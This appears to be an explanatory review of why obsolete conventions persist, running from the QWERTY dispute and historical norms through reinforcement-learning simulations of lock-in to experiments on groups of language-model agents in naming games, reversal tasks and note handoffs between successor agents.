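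The norm may also have acquired new supports. Alesina and colleagues point out that a society that believes in unequal roles for men and women may write those beliefs into laws on property or parental leave, or specialise in industries that rely on physical strength. The beliefs then suit the laws and jobs, as workers' attitudes suited their firm's management in Belloc and Bowles's example. If so, a woman who ignored the norm could be worse off for it long after her country had stopped using ox-drawn ploughs. The group might still gain by changing its beliefs, laws and industries together, but the persistence studies do not measure that gain. Some men might not share in it, since they may benefit from less competition for jobs when women are kept out.

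The pogroms fit the idea of an obsolete norm even less well, because persecution was a catastrophe for its victims from the beginning and so never served the whole community. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that antisemitism lasted without direct economic benefits and in places where Jews had been largely absent for centuries, though they do not regard the evidence as conclusive. If they are right, people can pass on a hatred that brings them no material advantage. The harm that footbinding and female genital cutting do to those who undergo them is much easier to establish than the harm done by a belief about work.

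### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists have had a similar argument about typewriter keyboards. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout, as an example of path dependence, in which early events shape people's later options and choices. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists could use them. David believed that the Dvorak layout, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, was faster. If it was, typists and offices were locked into a slower layout, like a group that keeps shaking hands when it would do better to nod.

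Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that David had not shown that Dvorak was better than QWERTY. David had relied on US Navy trials from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to Dvorak soon made up the cost of retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the trials were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. They preferred a government test from 1956, which found that retraining typists on Dvorak had no advantage over giving them more practice on QWERTY. Researchers still disagree about whether any other layout is clearly better.

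The disagreement matters because a small difference in speed can change the conclusion. Suppose a typist loses the equivalent of 100 hours of work to retraining. If the new layout makes them 5% faster, they recover that time after 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work. If it makes them 1% faster, they need 10,000 hours, which many typists would never reach. A test that was wrong by four percentage points could therefore make a sensible habit look like a mistake, or the reverse.

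Liebowitz and Margolis argued that path dependence need not be inefficient. History may settle which of two equally good standards people use. People may also choose a standard that seems best at the time and learn only later that another would have been better. Neither case shows that people are now passing up an available gain. They are doing so only if the benefit of switching exceeds the cost and something still prevents them from switching. Liebowitz and Margolis thought such cases should be rare in private markets and knew of no real example.

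One reason to expect inferior conventions to be rare is that somebody can often profit from replacing them. A company that sold a much faster keyboard could offer free training and recover the expense from later sales. This argument is weaker for social norms, because nobody owns a greeting such as a nod or can charge people for using it. Inferior norms might therefore persist even where a market would replace an inferior product.

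QWERTY has also become a weaker example of coordination than it was in David's account, because the need to match others no longer explains much of its survival. Anyone with a computer can now change the keyboard layout without waiting for an employer or other typists, yet few people do. Perhaps the gain is too small to justify retraining, or perhaps people prefer what they are used to.

Economists have a similar dispute about videotapes. Some think VHS defeated its rival Betamax because an early lead encouraged shops to stock more VHS tapes, which encouraged customers to buy VHS players. Others think VHS would have won anyway because its tapes could record for longer. Even people with full information about both formats could disagree about which was better if they judged them by different features.

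## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning get stuck in old conventions?

Simulations let researchers control payoffs, as laboratory experiments do, and avoid the doubts about historical cases such as the plough and the keyboard. In reinforcement learning, a software agent starts knowing nothing about a game and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Simple agents of this kind have no attachment to tradition and no beliefs about what others approve of, but a group of them can still get stuck in an old convention after the payoffs change.

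### How a learner comes to rank A above B

The simplest learner stores one number for each action, an estimate of what the action pays. In most meetings it picks the action with the higher estimate, and now and then it explores by picking at random. It then moves the estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards the reward:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets how far an estimate moves toward the latest payoff. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 3 for A falls to 2.8 after a meeting with a payoff of 1. This rule is a simplified form of Q-learning, a standard method.

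Suppose a group of these learners has settled on the handshake (A) and each picks at random 10% of the time. Half of the random picks are B, so 5% of all choices are B. Before the payoff shift, A earned 2.85 on average and B earned 0.05. After the shift to *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, A earns 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and B earns 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. The learners' estimates adjust to both changes, but the estimate for A remains higher. They are correct that B earns less while nearly everyone else plays A, and more experience would only make their estimates more precise.

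B earns more than A only if over a quarter of all choices are B, the tipping threshold for these payoffs. Only half of random picks are B, so agents would have to pick at random more than half the time to cross that threshold.

| Random picks | Average reward from A | Average reward from B | Meetings in which an agent matches on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.015 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1 in 400 |
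| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 in 16 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 in 11 |

Designers often lower the exploration rate as training goes on, because random picks reduce the agents' rewards. In a group that has settled on A, picking at random 10% of the time cuts the average reward from 1 to 0.91. But agents can discover the reward for matching on B only when both pick B at random in the same meeting, so a tenfold drop in exploration makes that discovery a hundred times rarer.

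If exploration stops altogether before the shift, the estimate for B stays at 0.05 permanently. The group would then keep playing A even if B's payoff became 3 regardless of the partner's action. A would no longer be an equilibrium, and it would persist only because no agent tried B.

A temporary increase in exploration can move a group out of an old convention, and the effect can last after exploration falls again. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse a smooth version of Q-learning in which agents explore promising actions more than poor ones. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(*r*/δ), where *r* is its expected reward and δ is the exploration rate. They show that where a group ends up depends on the whole history of exploration rates, not just the final one.

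Their formula gives a much lower threshold for the handshake game than uniformly random choices do. After the shift, the group stays near A until δ reaches about 0.28, when only 7.5% of choices are B. Beyond that point, each extra choice of B raises B's reward enough to prompt more choices of B, and the group moves all the way to B. It stays there when δ returns to zero.

Exploration can also do harm, and Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in some games the resulting loss has no upper limit. In the earlier cooperation game, cooperating gains 3 if the other player also cooperates and loses 6 if not. If agents start out cooperating and then choose at random more than two thirds of the time, they learn not to cooperate, and they don't return to cooperating when the exploration ends.

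### When the network itself stops learning

Most modern agents use a neural network instead of a short list of estimates, which adds another way to get stuck. A network can gradually become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity as a network's ability to adapt to changing data and sorts more than 50 proposed remedies.

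The learner with two estimates has no network and still gets stuck, so lock-in does not require loss of plasticity. Moving a stuck agent into a group that plays B could distinguish the two. With α = 0.1, the learner with two estimates would come to prefer B within 18 meetings, because A now earns no reward and the estimate for A soon drops below 0.15. An agent whose network had lost plasticity would adapt slowly even in the new group.

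In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained single agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise and found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. Noise could speed up the loss in harder tasks but helped preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more harm than gradual plasticity loss.

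*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that how widely an agent varies its actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. A designer who changes the exploration rate may therefore also change the agent's loss of plasticity.

Researchers have looked for plasticity loss in groups of agents, but not for its effect on an obsolete convention. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn a series of cooperative tasks, trained teams on the same ten tasks repeatedly. Their performance declined and more of their neurons became inactive, but they lost notably less plasticity than agents in earlier single-agent studies, even over more than 10 billion steps. *MEAL* tentatively suggests that the loss was smaller because each task had its own output layer, which reduced interference between tasks.

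Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a payoff shift in *Stagnant Neuron*. Two agents learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first, where their payoff estimates settled at a clearly larger error than the first time. In a combat game, teams that returned to a task they had once mastered did worse than teams learning it from scratch with the same amount of training. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to neurons with large weights and tiny updates, most of them in the part of the system that combines the agents' separate estimates into one for the team.

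That shared component also makes the result weak evidence about conventions. The agents train together on a common reward, so neither has to work out whether switching alone would raise the reward. The experiment with payoff tables measured errors in estimates and did not test whether the pair kept an old joint action. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026), a paper on teams of drones, lists overfitting to early coordination patterns as a possible failure in groups and describes work on plasticity in multi-agent coordination as sparse.

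### Swapping the payoffs of two norms

Few studies let agents settle on a convention and then reverse the payoffs. The closest is *Understanding Norm Change* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017), but its agents copy successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards over time. Two agents who choose the same action each get its full payoff, as in the handshake game. An agent whose partner chooses differently gets a share 1 − *c* of its own action's payoff, where *c* is the need for coordination. That agent gets nothing when *c* = 1, and the partner's choice has no effect on its payoff when *c* = 0.

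If the old norm gives a payoff of *a* and the better one gives *b*, an agent that switches alone loses a fraction *c* of *b* and gets (1 − *c*)*b*. The old norm remains an equilibrium when *c* is at least (*b* − *a*)/*b*. With payoffs of 1 and 3, that threshold is two thirds.

De and colleagues placed 2,500 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. One norm had a payoff of 1.15 and the other 1, and the payoffs swapped after 2,500 of the 6,000 rounds. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times each with the need for coordination, *c*, set to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Populations with a lower *c* changed norms faster, and a high enough *c* could prevent the change altogether. By the formula, the old norm remained an equilibrium as long as *c* exceeded 0.13, as it did in every run. Any population that left it must have done so because random tries took hold locally and spread between neighbours.

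In a large population that mixes freely, a greater need for coordination (a higher *c*) slows the spread of the new norm at first but speeds it up once the norm's share passes *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is three quarters with payoffs of 1 and 3. The students in Duffy and Lafky's experiment showed the same pattern under high pressure.

In a further simulation, agents copied their neighbours' exploration rates as well as their actions, and the payoffs swapped every 75 rounds. Most of the population ended up with low exploration rates when *c* was high, while higher rates survived when it was lower. A high *c* means a larger penalty for mismatches, so picking at random reduces an agent's payoff more. Exploration therefore declines in the populations that would need a lot of it to escape an old norm.

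*Understanding Norm Change* leaves open whether reward learners would behave the same way. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) changes the rewards of learning agents, but it studies whether cooperation survives in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where it still benefits the group. Its method keeps agents cooperating when the payoffs change, which is useful in those games but would be a flaw if the behaviour had become obsolete. A direct test would train ordinary reward learners until they had a convention, then reverse the payoffs and vary the exploration rate. The calculation above predicts the result for the simplest learners, but networks that learn long sequences of actions could behave differently.

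### Learned conventions that shift, and rules that pass on

Köster, McKee and colleagues studied agents of that more complex kind in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). Their 24 agents, each with its own neural network, moved around a field of berries in up to five colours. An agent earned a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and could replant unripe berries in a colour of its choice. Berries ripened much faster when more of the field was the same colour, so all the agents gained if they settled on one colour.

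Köster and colleagues found that populations occasionally moved between stable conventions during long training, even though no payoff changed. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red and the rest belonged to smaller groups that preferred blue, green or yellow. Each group began by planting its own colour. Green and yellow survived for a time as secondary colours, then support for yellow collapsed. The blue group, and later the yellow group, learned to plant red although they liked it less. The pattern shifted because the learning of some agents changed what the others encountered.

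Another of their results is closer to an obsolete norm. When every agent preferred red but the field started entirely yellow, the agents did not establish red or pursue it strongly, although a red field would have doubled each agent's reward per berry. The paper gives no figures for this result. The field returned to yellow at the start of each episode, so the agents would have had to replant it every time.

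Köster and colleagues compare this kind of learning to habit. An agent that stores values from experience has to relearn them when an outcome loses its worth, whereas an agent that plans with a model of the world can adjust at once. But planning solves only part of the problem in a coordination game, because an agent that switched alone would still get 0.

Agents can also learn a norm as an explicit rule. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that assume everyone follows the same rules and watch others to update the probability of each of 68 possible rules. Agents that broke a rule they believed to be in force were penalized for the act itself. In a group of six, a novice replaced each agent that reached the end of its lifespan.

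A ban on picking too many apples passed from one generation to the next even when agents lived only 50 steps. Duties were harder to pass on, and a rule that cleaners must clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty faded even when agents lived 600 steps. Only two agents were cleaners, so a novice had only one other cleaner to learn from. Agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps and often abandoned a duty halfway through, so others had less to observe.

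These agents readily picked up rules that did not exist. In a group with five real rules, a newcomer had accepted 83% of them by the end of an episode, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some newcomers inferred that moving was banned whenever the river was more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning meant they never saw anyone move when it was that dirty. When groups started with no rules, many of the rules that emerged had no function.

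The payoffs did not change in these experiments either, but the learning method suggests what would happen if they did. An agent's belief in a rule depends on whether others comply, regardless of whether complying is still beneficial. Novices should therefore learn a ban that has lost its purpose as easily as a useful one, as long as the penalty for breaking it stays high enough to deter them.

### Breaking up an established convention

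*Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions* (Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to dislodge conventions on purpose among 1,000 Q-learners choosing among ten actions. After 5,000 steps, most agents had settled on the same one. The agents picked at random 25% of the time, which gave each alternative only about 2.5% of the choices, far too few to overtake the convention.

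The researchers then replaced some of the best-connected agents with ones that always played the second most popular action. In networks where a few agents had many links, 20 replacements did not overturn the convention, but 40 (4% of the population) did. In random networks, more than 50 were needed, and 100 were enough. Such small shares were enough because agents met only their network neighbours, about six each on average in the random networks. A few fixed agents could account for much of a learner's experience, and each learner that switched then influenced its own neighbours.

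An intervention also had to last long enough. When the researchers withdrew the 40 agents after 500 steps, the old convention quickly recovered, except among a small group of agents that stayed with the new one. After 1,000 steps, the new convention had permanently overtaken the old one. In networks made up of tight clusters, this took 1,500 steps.

Agents could also unsettle a convention without agreeing on a replacement. When 100 fixed agents played a mixture of unpopular actions, the old convention collapsed and a new one later emerged, but which one was unpredictable. A group that dropped an obsolete norm this way would risk ending up with one that is no better.

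*Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018) reports a similar intervention in a game with heavy penalties for some mismatches. Replacing the 20 most central of 100 agents changed the norm when there were three actions, but failed to as the number of actions grew. Marchant and colleagues had found similar results across different numbers of actions, so the difference may be due to the penalties or the more elaborate learning method.

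Small groups of agents can keep an old convention after most of the population has changed. Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen (2011), in *Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence*, found that about 99% of their networks with highly connected hubs did not reach complete agreement within a million steps. One cause was a structure they call a claw, in which several agents are linked only to a central agent.

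Suppose the central agent has four such dependants and one link to the rest of the network, where everyone has moved to B. If it meets all five equally often, it earns 0.8 on average by playing A and 0.6 by playing B, even after the payoff shift, so it keeps playing A. Its dependants meet nobody else, so they keep playing A too. Villatoro and colleagues got rid of these pockets by letting agents observe others beyond their usual partners and replace links that kept producing mismatches.

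The competing conventions were equally good in both Marchant's and Villatoro's studies. A better alternative should be easier to establish because its tipping threshold is lower, but neither study tested this.

### Steering a partner to something better

The interventions above rely on agents whose behavior the researchers have fixed. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) instead trained agents to push for a better convention themselves. Earlier methods usually train an agent with partners that each stick to one convention, so it learns to go along with whatever its partner does, even when the result is poor. Sriraman and colleagues added partners that could follow several conventions, though never all of them, so to do well an agent had to find out which ones its partner could follow.

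The trained agents steered their partners. In a 20-round matching game where each convention had a different payoff, they held out for a better option for three to six rounds with a partner that would not change, while agents trained by most other methods gave in after one to three. Across three types of task with unequal payoffs, they earned 10–50% more than agents trained by other methods when the partner could adapt, and up to 5% less when it could not.

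The handshake game shows why insisting on the better convention is a good bet with a single partner. Over 20 rounds, two agents that keep playing A earn 20 each. An agent that plays B for four rounds and then goes back to A earns 16, but it earns 48 if its partner switches to B from the fifth round on. Insisting on B therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the partner follows is greater than one in eight. In a group of 21 that meets at random, the agent would usually play those four rounds with four different partners, each of whom would see B once and then meet someone else playing A.

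ConventionPlay's agents worked only in pairs, and their partners had already learned the better convention in training. The payoffs also stayed the same after training. The experiments show that agents can learn to test whether a poor convention is necessary, but they did not test whether agents would notice that a good convention had become obsolete.

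## Do groups of language-model agents keep conventions that no longer pay?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. With instructions, a memory and tools, it can work as an agent. The reinforcement learners in the last section adjusted their estimates after every meeting, but a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while it works. It adapts by reading text about what has happened so far. A convention can therefore be stored in the weights, the instructions or the memory, and replacing an agent clears only some of these.

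### Where a convention can sit

Every copy of a model shares the same weights, and so the same leanings. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let agents with empty memories pick any letter of the alphabet. The agents overwhelmingly picked A, and groups of them also settled on A.

Weights can also encode habits from games that people have written about. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve models on classic games with the usual payoffs and with altered ones. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, people often defect in the last round because their partner can no longer retaliate. In one altered version, cooperating always had a higher payoff than defecting. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds of that version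 but defected in 32% of the final rounds. Defecting gained it nothing, so it was probably following a pattern from its training text.

Instructions are easier to change because an operator can rewrite them for every agent at once, but small changes can have large effects. In Bin Tareaf's baseline runs, groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents never agreed on a name for an object, but they always did when their instructions described each agent as self-interested. Groups of Phi-3 agents agreed in 90% of runs when their character was described in a sentence, and in none when the same description was in a table.

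An agent's own memory is often a list of its last few interactions. Old entries drop out, but if the group always follows the same convention, each new interaction adds another example of it. Agents may also read shared records, such as notes from their predecessors, which can outlast the agents that wrote them.

Unlike a person, who brings habits from elsewhere when joining a group, a new language-model agent may be a copy of the member it replaces. The copy has the same weights and instructions and can read the same notes, so it differs from its predecessor only in its memory.

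### Agreeing on a letter

Flint Ashery and colleagues used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In most runs, a group had 24 agents, all using the same language model. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the choices and scores from its last five meetings. The instructions described a game between two players and never mentioned a group.

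Groups agreed on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 took about as long as groups of 24. Some letters won far more often than chance would predict. When the only options were Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B agents with empty memories chose each about half the time, yet all 40 groups settled on M.

The researchers call this a collective bias and traced it to how agents responded to their early history. An agent that had succeeded with a letter almost always repeated it, and one that had failed once almost always switched to its partner's letter. After two failures, agents that had named M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had named Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry reinforced itself as more agents met partners who named M.

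Once a group had agreed, the researchers added a committed minority that always named the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

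Llama-3.1 groups that started with Q drifted to M without any committed agents. Q and M had equal payoffs throughout, so the model's bias caused the kind of shift that a difference in payoffs would cause in the handshake game. A convention that a model is biased toward might therefore survive a payoff change that would end one it is biased against, and a group might drop a convention that works well even when no alternative has a higher payoff.

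The thresholds are rough estimates from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama-3, whose agents also remembered three meetings instead of five. For the other models, a minority had 30 rounds to succeed, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Larger groups are more predictable in which convention they adopt. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible short history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Interaction could strengthen a model's initial leaning, create one where none existed, or reverse it. Llama agents on their own preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same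 word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Every agent in these simulations began with an empty memory, so the results show which convention a new group will form, but not whether an old group would give up a different one. A convention that new groups favor is not always harder to overturn. Of 40 Claude groups that started afresh, 26 settled on M, but overturning M took as large a minority as overturning Q.

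### Had the models read about this game?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may have recognised the experiment. Their training text includes work on coordination games, so they might have learned from it that players should repeat a successful choice and that groups usually converge. The objection also applies to obsolete conventions, since an agent might keep one only because its training text describes people doing so.

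In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that every model they asked interpreted the game as involving one partner, not a population. If each agent had stuck to the first letter that worked with one partner, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent following a script also would not have given up an established letter when a minority pushed for another.

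Bin Tareaf's experiments support part of each side's case. In the baseline naming game, six models each reached agreement as early as the test could detect, after 50 meetings. In the five whose full records survive, agents matched in all of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, these five took 75 to 129 meetings and still settled on the same name as before. So the agents shared a preference for that name, but they had to adjust to each other somewhat once the list no longer gave them a common cue. A standard simulation without any such preference took 2,076 meetings. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting, so list order cannot explain their results.

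Shared preferences therefore explain much of how quickly some groups agree, but not how minorities change an established convention. The objection is stronger for behaviour that persists after the payoffs change. According to Bin Tareaf, paying agents to *mismatch* did not reverse the finding that conventions form. If so, some groups agreed on a name even though they would have earned more by disagreeing.

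### Which models tip

Bin Tareaf also measured how large a committed minority had to be to overturn the convention, using groups of 24 and minorities of 10% to 40%. The threshold in this table is the smallest share tested that did so in at least half the runs.

| Threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini |
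| Above 40% (never overturned) | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B |
| No convention to overturn | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |

This test did not include the twelfth model, a small one trained to reason at length. None of the thresholds falls within the 21% to 25% range that Bin Tareaf takes from a human experiment. Larger models do not consistently tip more easily. Within the Qwen3 family, the threshold is 30% for the two smallest models, 40% for the next in size and 20% for the largest.

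The two threshold studies used only models that either are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card or date from 2024 or earlier. Even when two groups run on models of similar ability, one can withstand twice as many dissenters as the other, so an operator would have to measure the threshold for the specific model and convention in use.

### When the payoffs change for a single agent

Studies of changed payoffs have mostly tested agents one at a time. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 choose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward changed without notice. All three models almost always repeated a choice that had been rewarded, but they switched much less readily after a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept choosing an option long after it had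 stopped being the better one. The other two adapted faster but still responded less to losses than people did.

When the handshake's payoff falls from 3 to 1, two people who shake hands still get a reward, so an agent that repeats whatever earned a reward meets no failure that would prompt it to change. The two-option test was easier in this respect because the old choice began to fail.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) offers one explanation of why models keep choosing an option after its rewards stop. It fitted models' choices with the same kind of updating rule as the simple learner's in the last section. When the options were equally good, the fitted learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22, and the models nearly always chose whichever option they currently rated higher. Suppose such an agent values A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, and A stops giving any reward.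 The agent ranks B higher after 12 failures at a learning rate of 0.09, or after five at 0.22. When one option was better, the fitted rates were higher, at 0.17 to 0.33.

Other results are more favourable to the models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that all the models except DeepSeek did better than people in a card-sorting test where the sorting rule changes without warning. But when they made mistakes, they more often applied the old rule, whereas people's mistakes were more often random. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), in sessions where the models had inferred how the task was structured, accuracy dropped to almost zero when the context switched, then recovered to about 80% after a single error. In the other sessions, they relearned each answer gradually.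 An agent may therefore adapt at once if it understands what kind of change has taken place.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested an agent on a task closer to everyday work, scheduling meetings over 90 turns. The agent had three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked at a time. The working group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65, but a call to a broken tool returned a failure. Ye also tried instructing the agent to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure.

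| Model | Tasks completed, no change | Tasks completed, change to an untried group | Turns that missed the untried group | The same, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 18% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 66% | 36% | 0% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 60% | 34% | 44% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 39% | 61% | 52% |

The first two columns of figures compare runs that shared the same history up to turn 40, so the drop comes from the change. The strongest model, gpt-5.5, coped mainly by calling several groups in the same turn, which got the work done but involved many useless calls. The other three more often settled into a fixed routine, and if it left out the group that worked, they could keep failing for many turns.

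These agents did not have to match anyone and could see their calls fail, so neither coordination nor hidden losses can explain why some of them carried on. The added instruction removed the problem for two models but did little for the other two. Writing "switch when it stops working" into a prompt is therefore not a reliable fix for weaker models.

### Groups that settle beside the best option

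In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly choose among 16 places in a row, numbered 0 to 15. The agents knew what each place paid and where their neighbours were. The reward was highest at place 12 and fell by a fixed amount *g* with each step away from it. Place 0 paid a separate bonus, and agents earned an extra point for being at the same place as their neighbours.

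The groups always bunched together, but some settled one to three places from the peak, where the payoff was highest, and stayed there. Qian attributes this to the extra point. If *g* is 0.25, an agent that leaves a group three places from the peak for the peak itself gains 0.75 but loses the extra point. This is the same kind of lock-in as in the handshake game, since the whole group would gain by moving together.

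That explanation may not cover every case. With *g* at 0.7, two of eight groups averaged place 10, two steps from the peak. If sharing a place is worth one point in total, an agent moving alone directly to place 12 could have gained 1.4 points and lost 1. Under the same payoffs, another group gathered almost entirely at place 0, where the bonus was 6, compared with 8.4 at the peak. These groups differed only by chance early in the run.

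Qian had also planned a test of how groups respond to small changes in the payoffs. The test was formally inconclusive because Qian could not calculate the planned measure of noise, so its results are only suggestive. Raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 did not attract groups to place 0. When *g* was lowered from 0.7 to 0.2, which cut the peak's reward to 2.4, all eight groups went to place 0. But each of these groups started afresh under its own payoffs. To test for hysteresis, one would have to let a group settle at the peak, then lower *g* and see whether the group moved. Qian's results show that agents can settle stably on an inferior option, but not whether they would stay with one that used to be the best.

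### What memory does to a convention

How much agents remember affects how firmly a convention holds. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) put 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in fixed networks where each agent had three neighbours and remembered its last two, five or ten meetings. When agents remembered more meetings, more competing letters were still in use at the end. In networks with no strong clusters, pairs chose the same letter 99.6% of the time with a memory of two meetings and 85% with a memory of ten. Agents that linked separate parts of a network did worst, because they kept meeting neighbours who used different letters.

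In clustered networks, groups with longer memories settled sooner, after about 190 meetings instead of 926, but different clusters usually settled on different letters. Similar pockets allowed old conventions to persist among Villatoro's reinforcement learners.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that agents' choices fitted a belief-based rule, which picks the best reply to what recent partners did, better than a rule that repeats whichever choice has brought the highest payoff. Suppose that agents in the handshake game follow the belief-based rule, know both payoffs and remember five partners. After the payoff shift, B is the better reply once more than a quarter of remembered partners have played it, so an agent should choose B if at least two of the five did.

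Suppose agents remember their last five meetings, and B now has a higher payoff than the established convention, A. If everyone remembers only A, nobody switches. But an agent that meets two committed B players within five meetings switches to B, and other agents then remember it as a B player. In a large group that mixes freely, a committed minority of about 3% would eventually bring everyone over. If A and B had equal payoffs, agents would need to remember three B players before switching, and the minority would have to be about 17%, which is not far from the 21% measured for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. With B's payoff higher, the minority needed is about 4% if agents remember ten meetings, and a single committed agent could be enough if they remember two. On this reasoning, language-model agents would keep an obsolete convention indefinitely if left alone, but would give it up if a small minority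 committed to the alternative. A strong bias towards A in the model could change that.

### What a successor inherits

If memory carries an agent's habits, a replacement that receives the old memory is likely to keep them. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, let 50 agents running on Qwen3.5-122B talk freely on simulated social media. Each agent had a fixed description of its character and a memory that it wrote for itself. The researchers then swapped either the descriptions or the memories between agents. In 20 pairs, each kind of swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having slightly more effect. The researchers measured general behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether a particular convention would transfer as well.

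Successor agents more often receive a summary than a whole memory. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one after another, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, a chain had typically learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory did in four attempts.

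Both correct facts and errors tended to carry over from one note to the next. With gpt-6.1-sol, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time. A wrong statement reappeared 60% of the time and was corrected only 16% of the time. If those rates stayed constant, about 39% of correct facts would persist through eight consecutive handoffs, compared with under 2% of wrong statements.

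The rules in Liu's worlds never changed, so these figures do not directly measure what happens to an outdated rule. An outdated rule was once correct, and how long it lasts after conditions change probably depends on whether anyone's experience contradicts it. An agent that follows a note recommending a broken tool will discover the fault, but a note forbidding something harmless gives agents no reason to test it. People in Partington's chains similarly passed on a ban on berries without saying why.

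Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could also read the full record of earlier attempts, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, on the worlds where they had lost most. Asking writers to mark which rules they had verified did not help. But if conditions had changed partway through, a full record could also mislead the writer, because most of its entries would describe the old conditions. The writer would need to know which entries were recent and give them more weight.

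Some research suggests that agents rely on memories that current evidence contradicts. For this finding, Liu cites STALE, a 2026 benchmark by Hanxiang Chao and co-authors that tests whether agents know when their memories are no longer valid, along with other work. An outdated memory is not necessarily a convention, though, and an agent that corrected its own memory would still face the problem of abandoning a convention before the others did.

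### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies lets a group establish a convention, reverses the payoffs and then replaces the members. Each covers part of the question.

| Kind of study | Group convention | Payoffs change during the run | Members replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming games | Yes | No | No |
| Economies of 20 agents | Yes | No | No |
| Reversal and tool tests | No | Yes | No |
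| Chains of handoff notes | No | No | Yes |
| Memory swaps | No | No | Partly |

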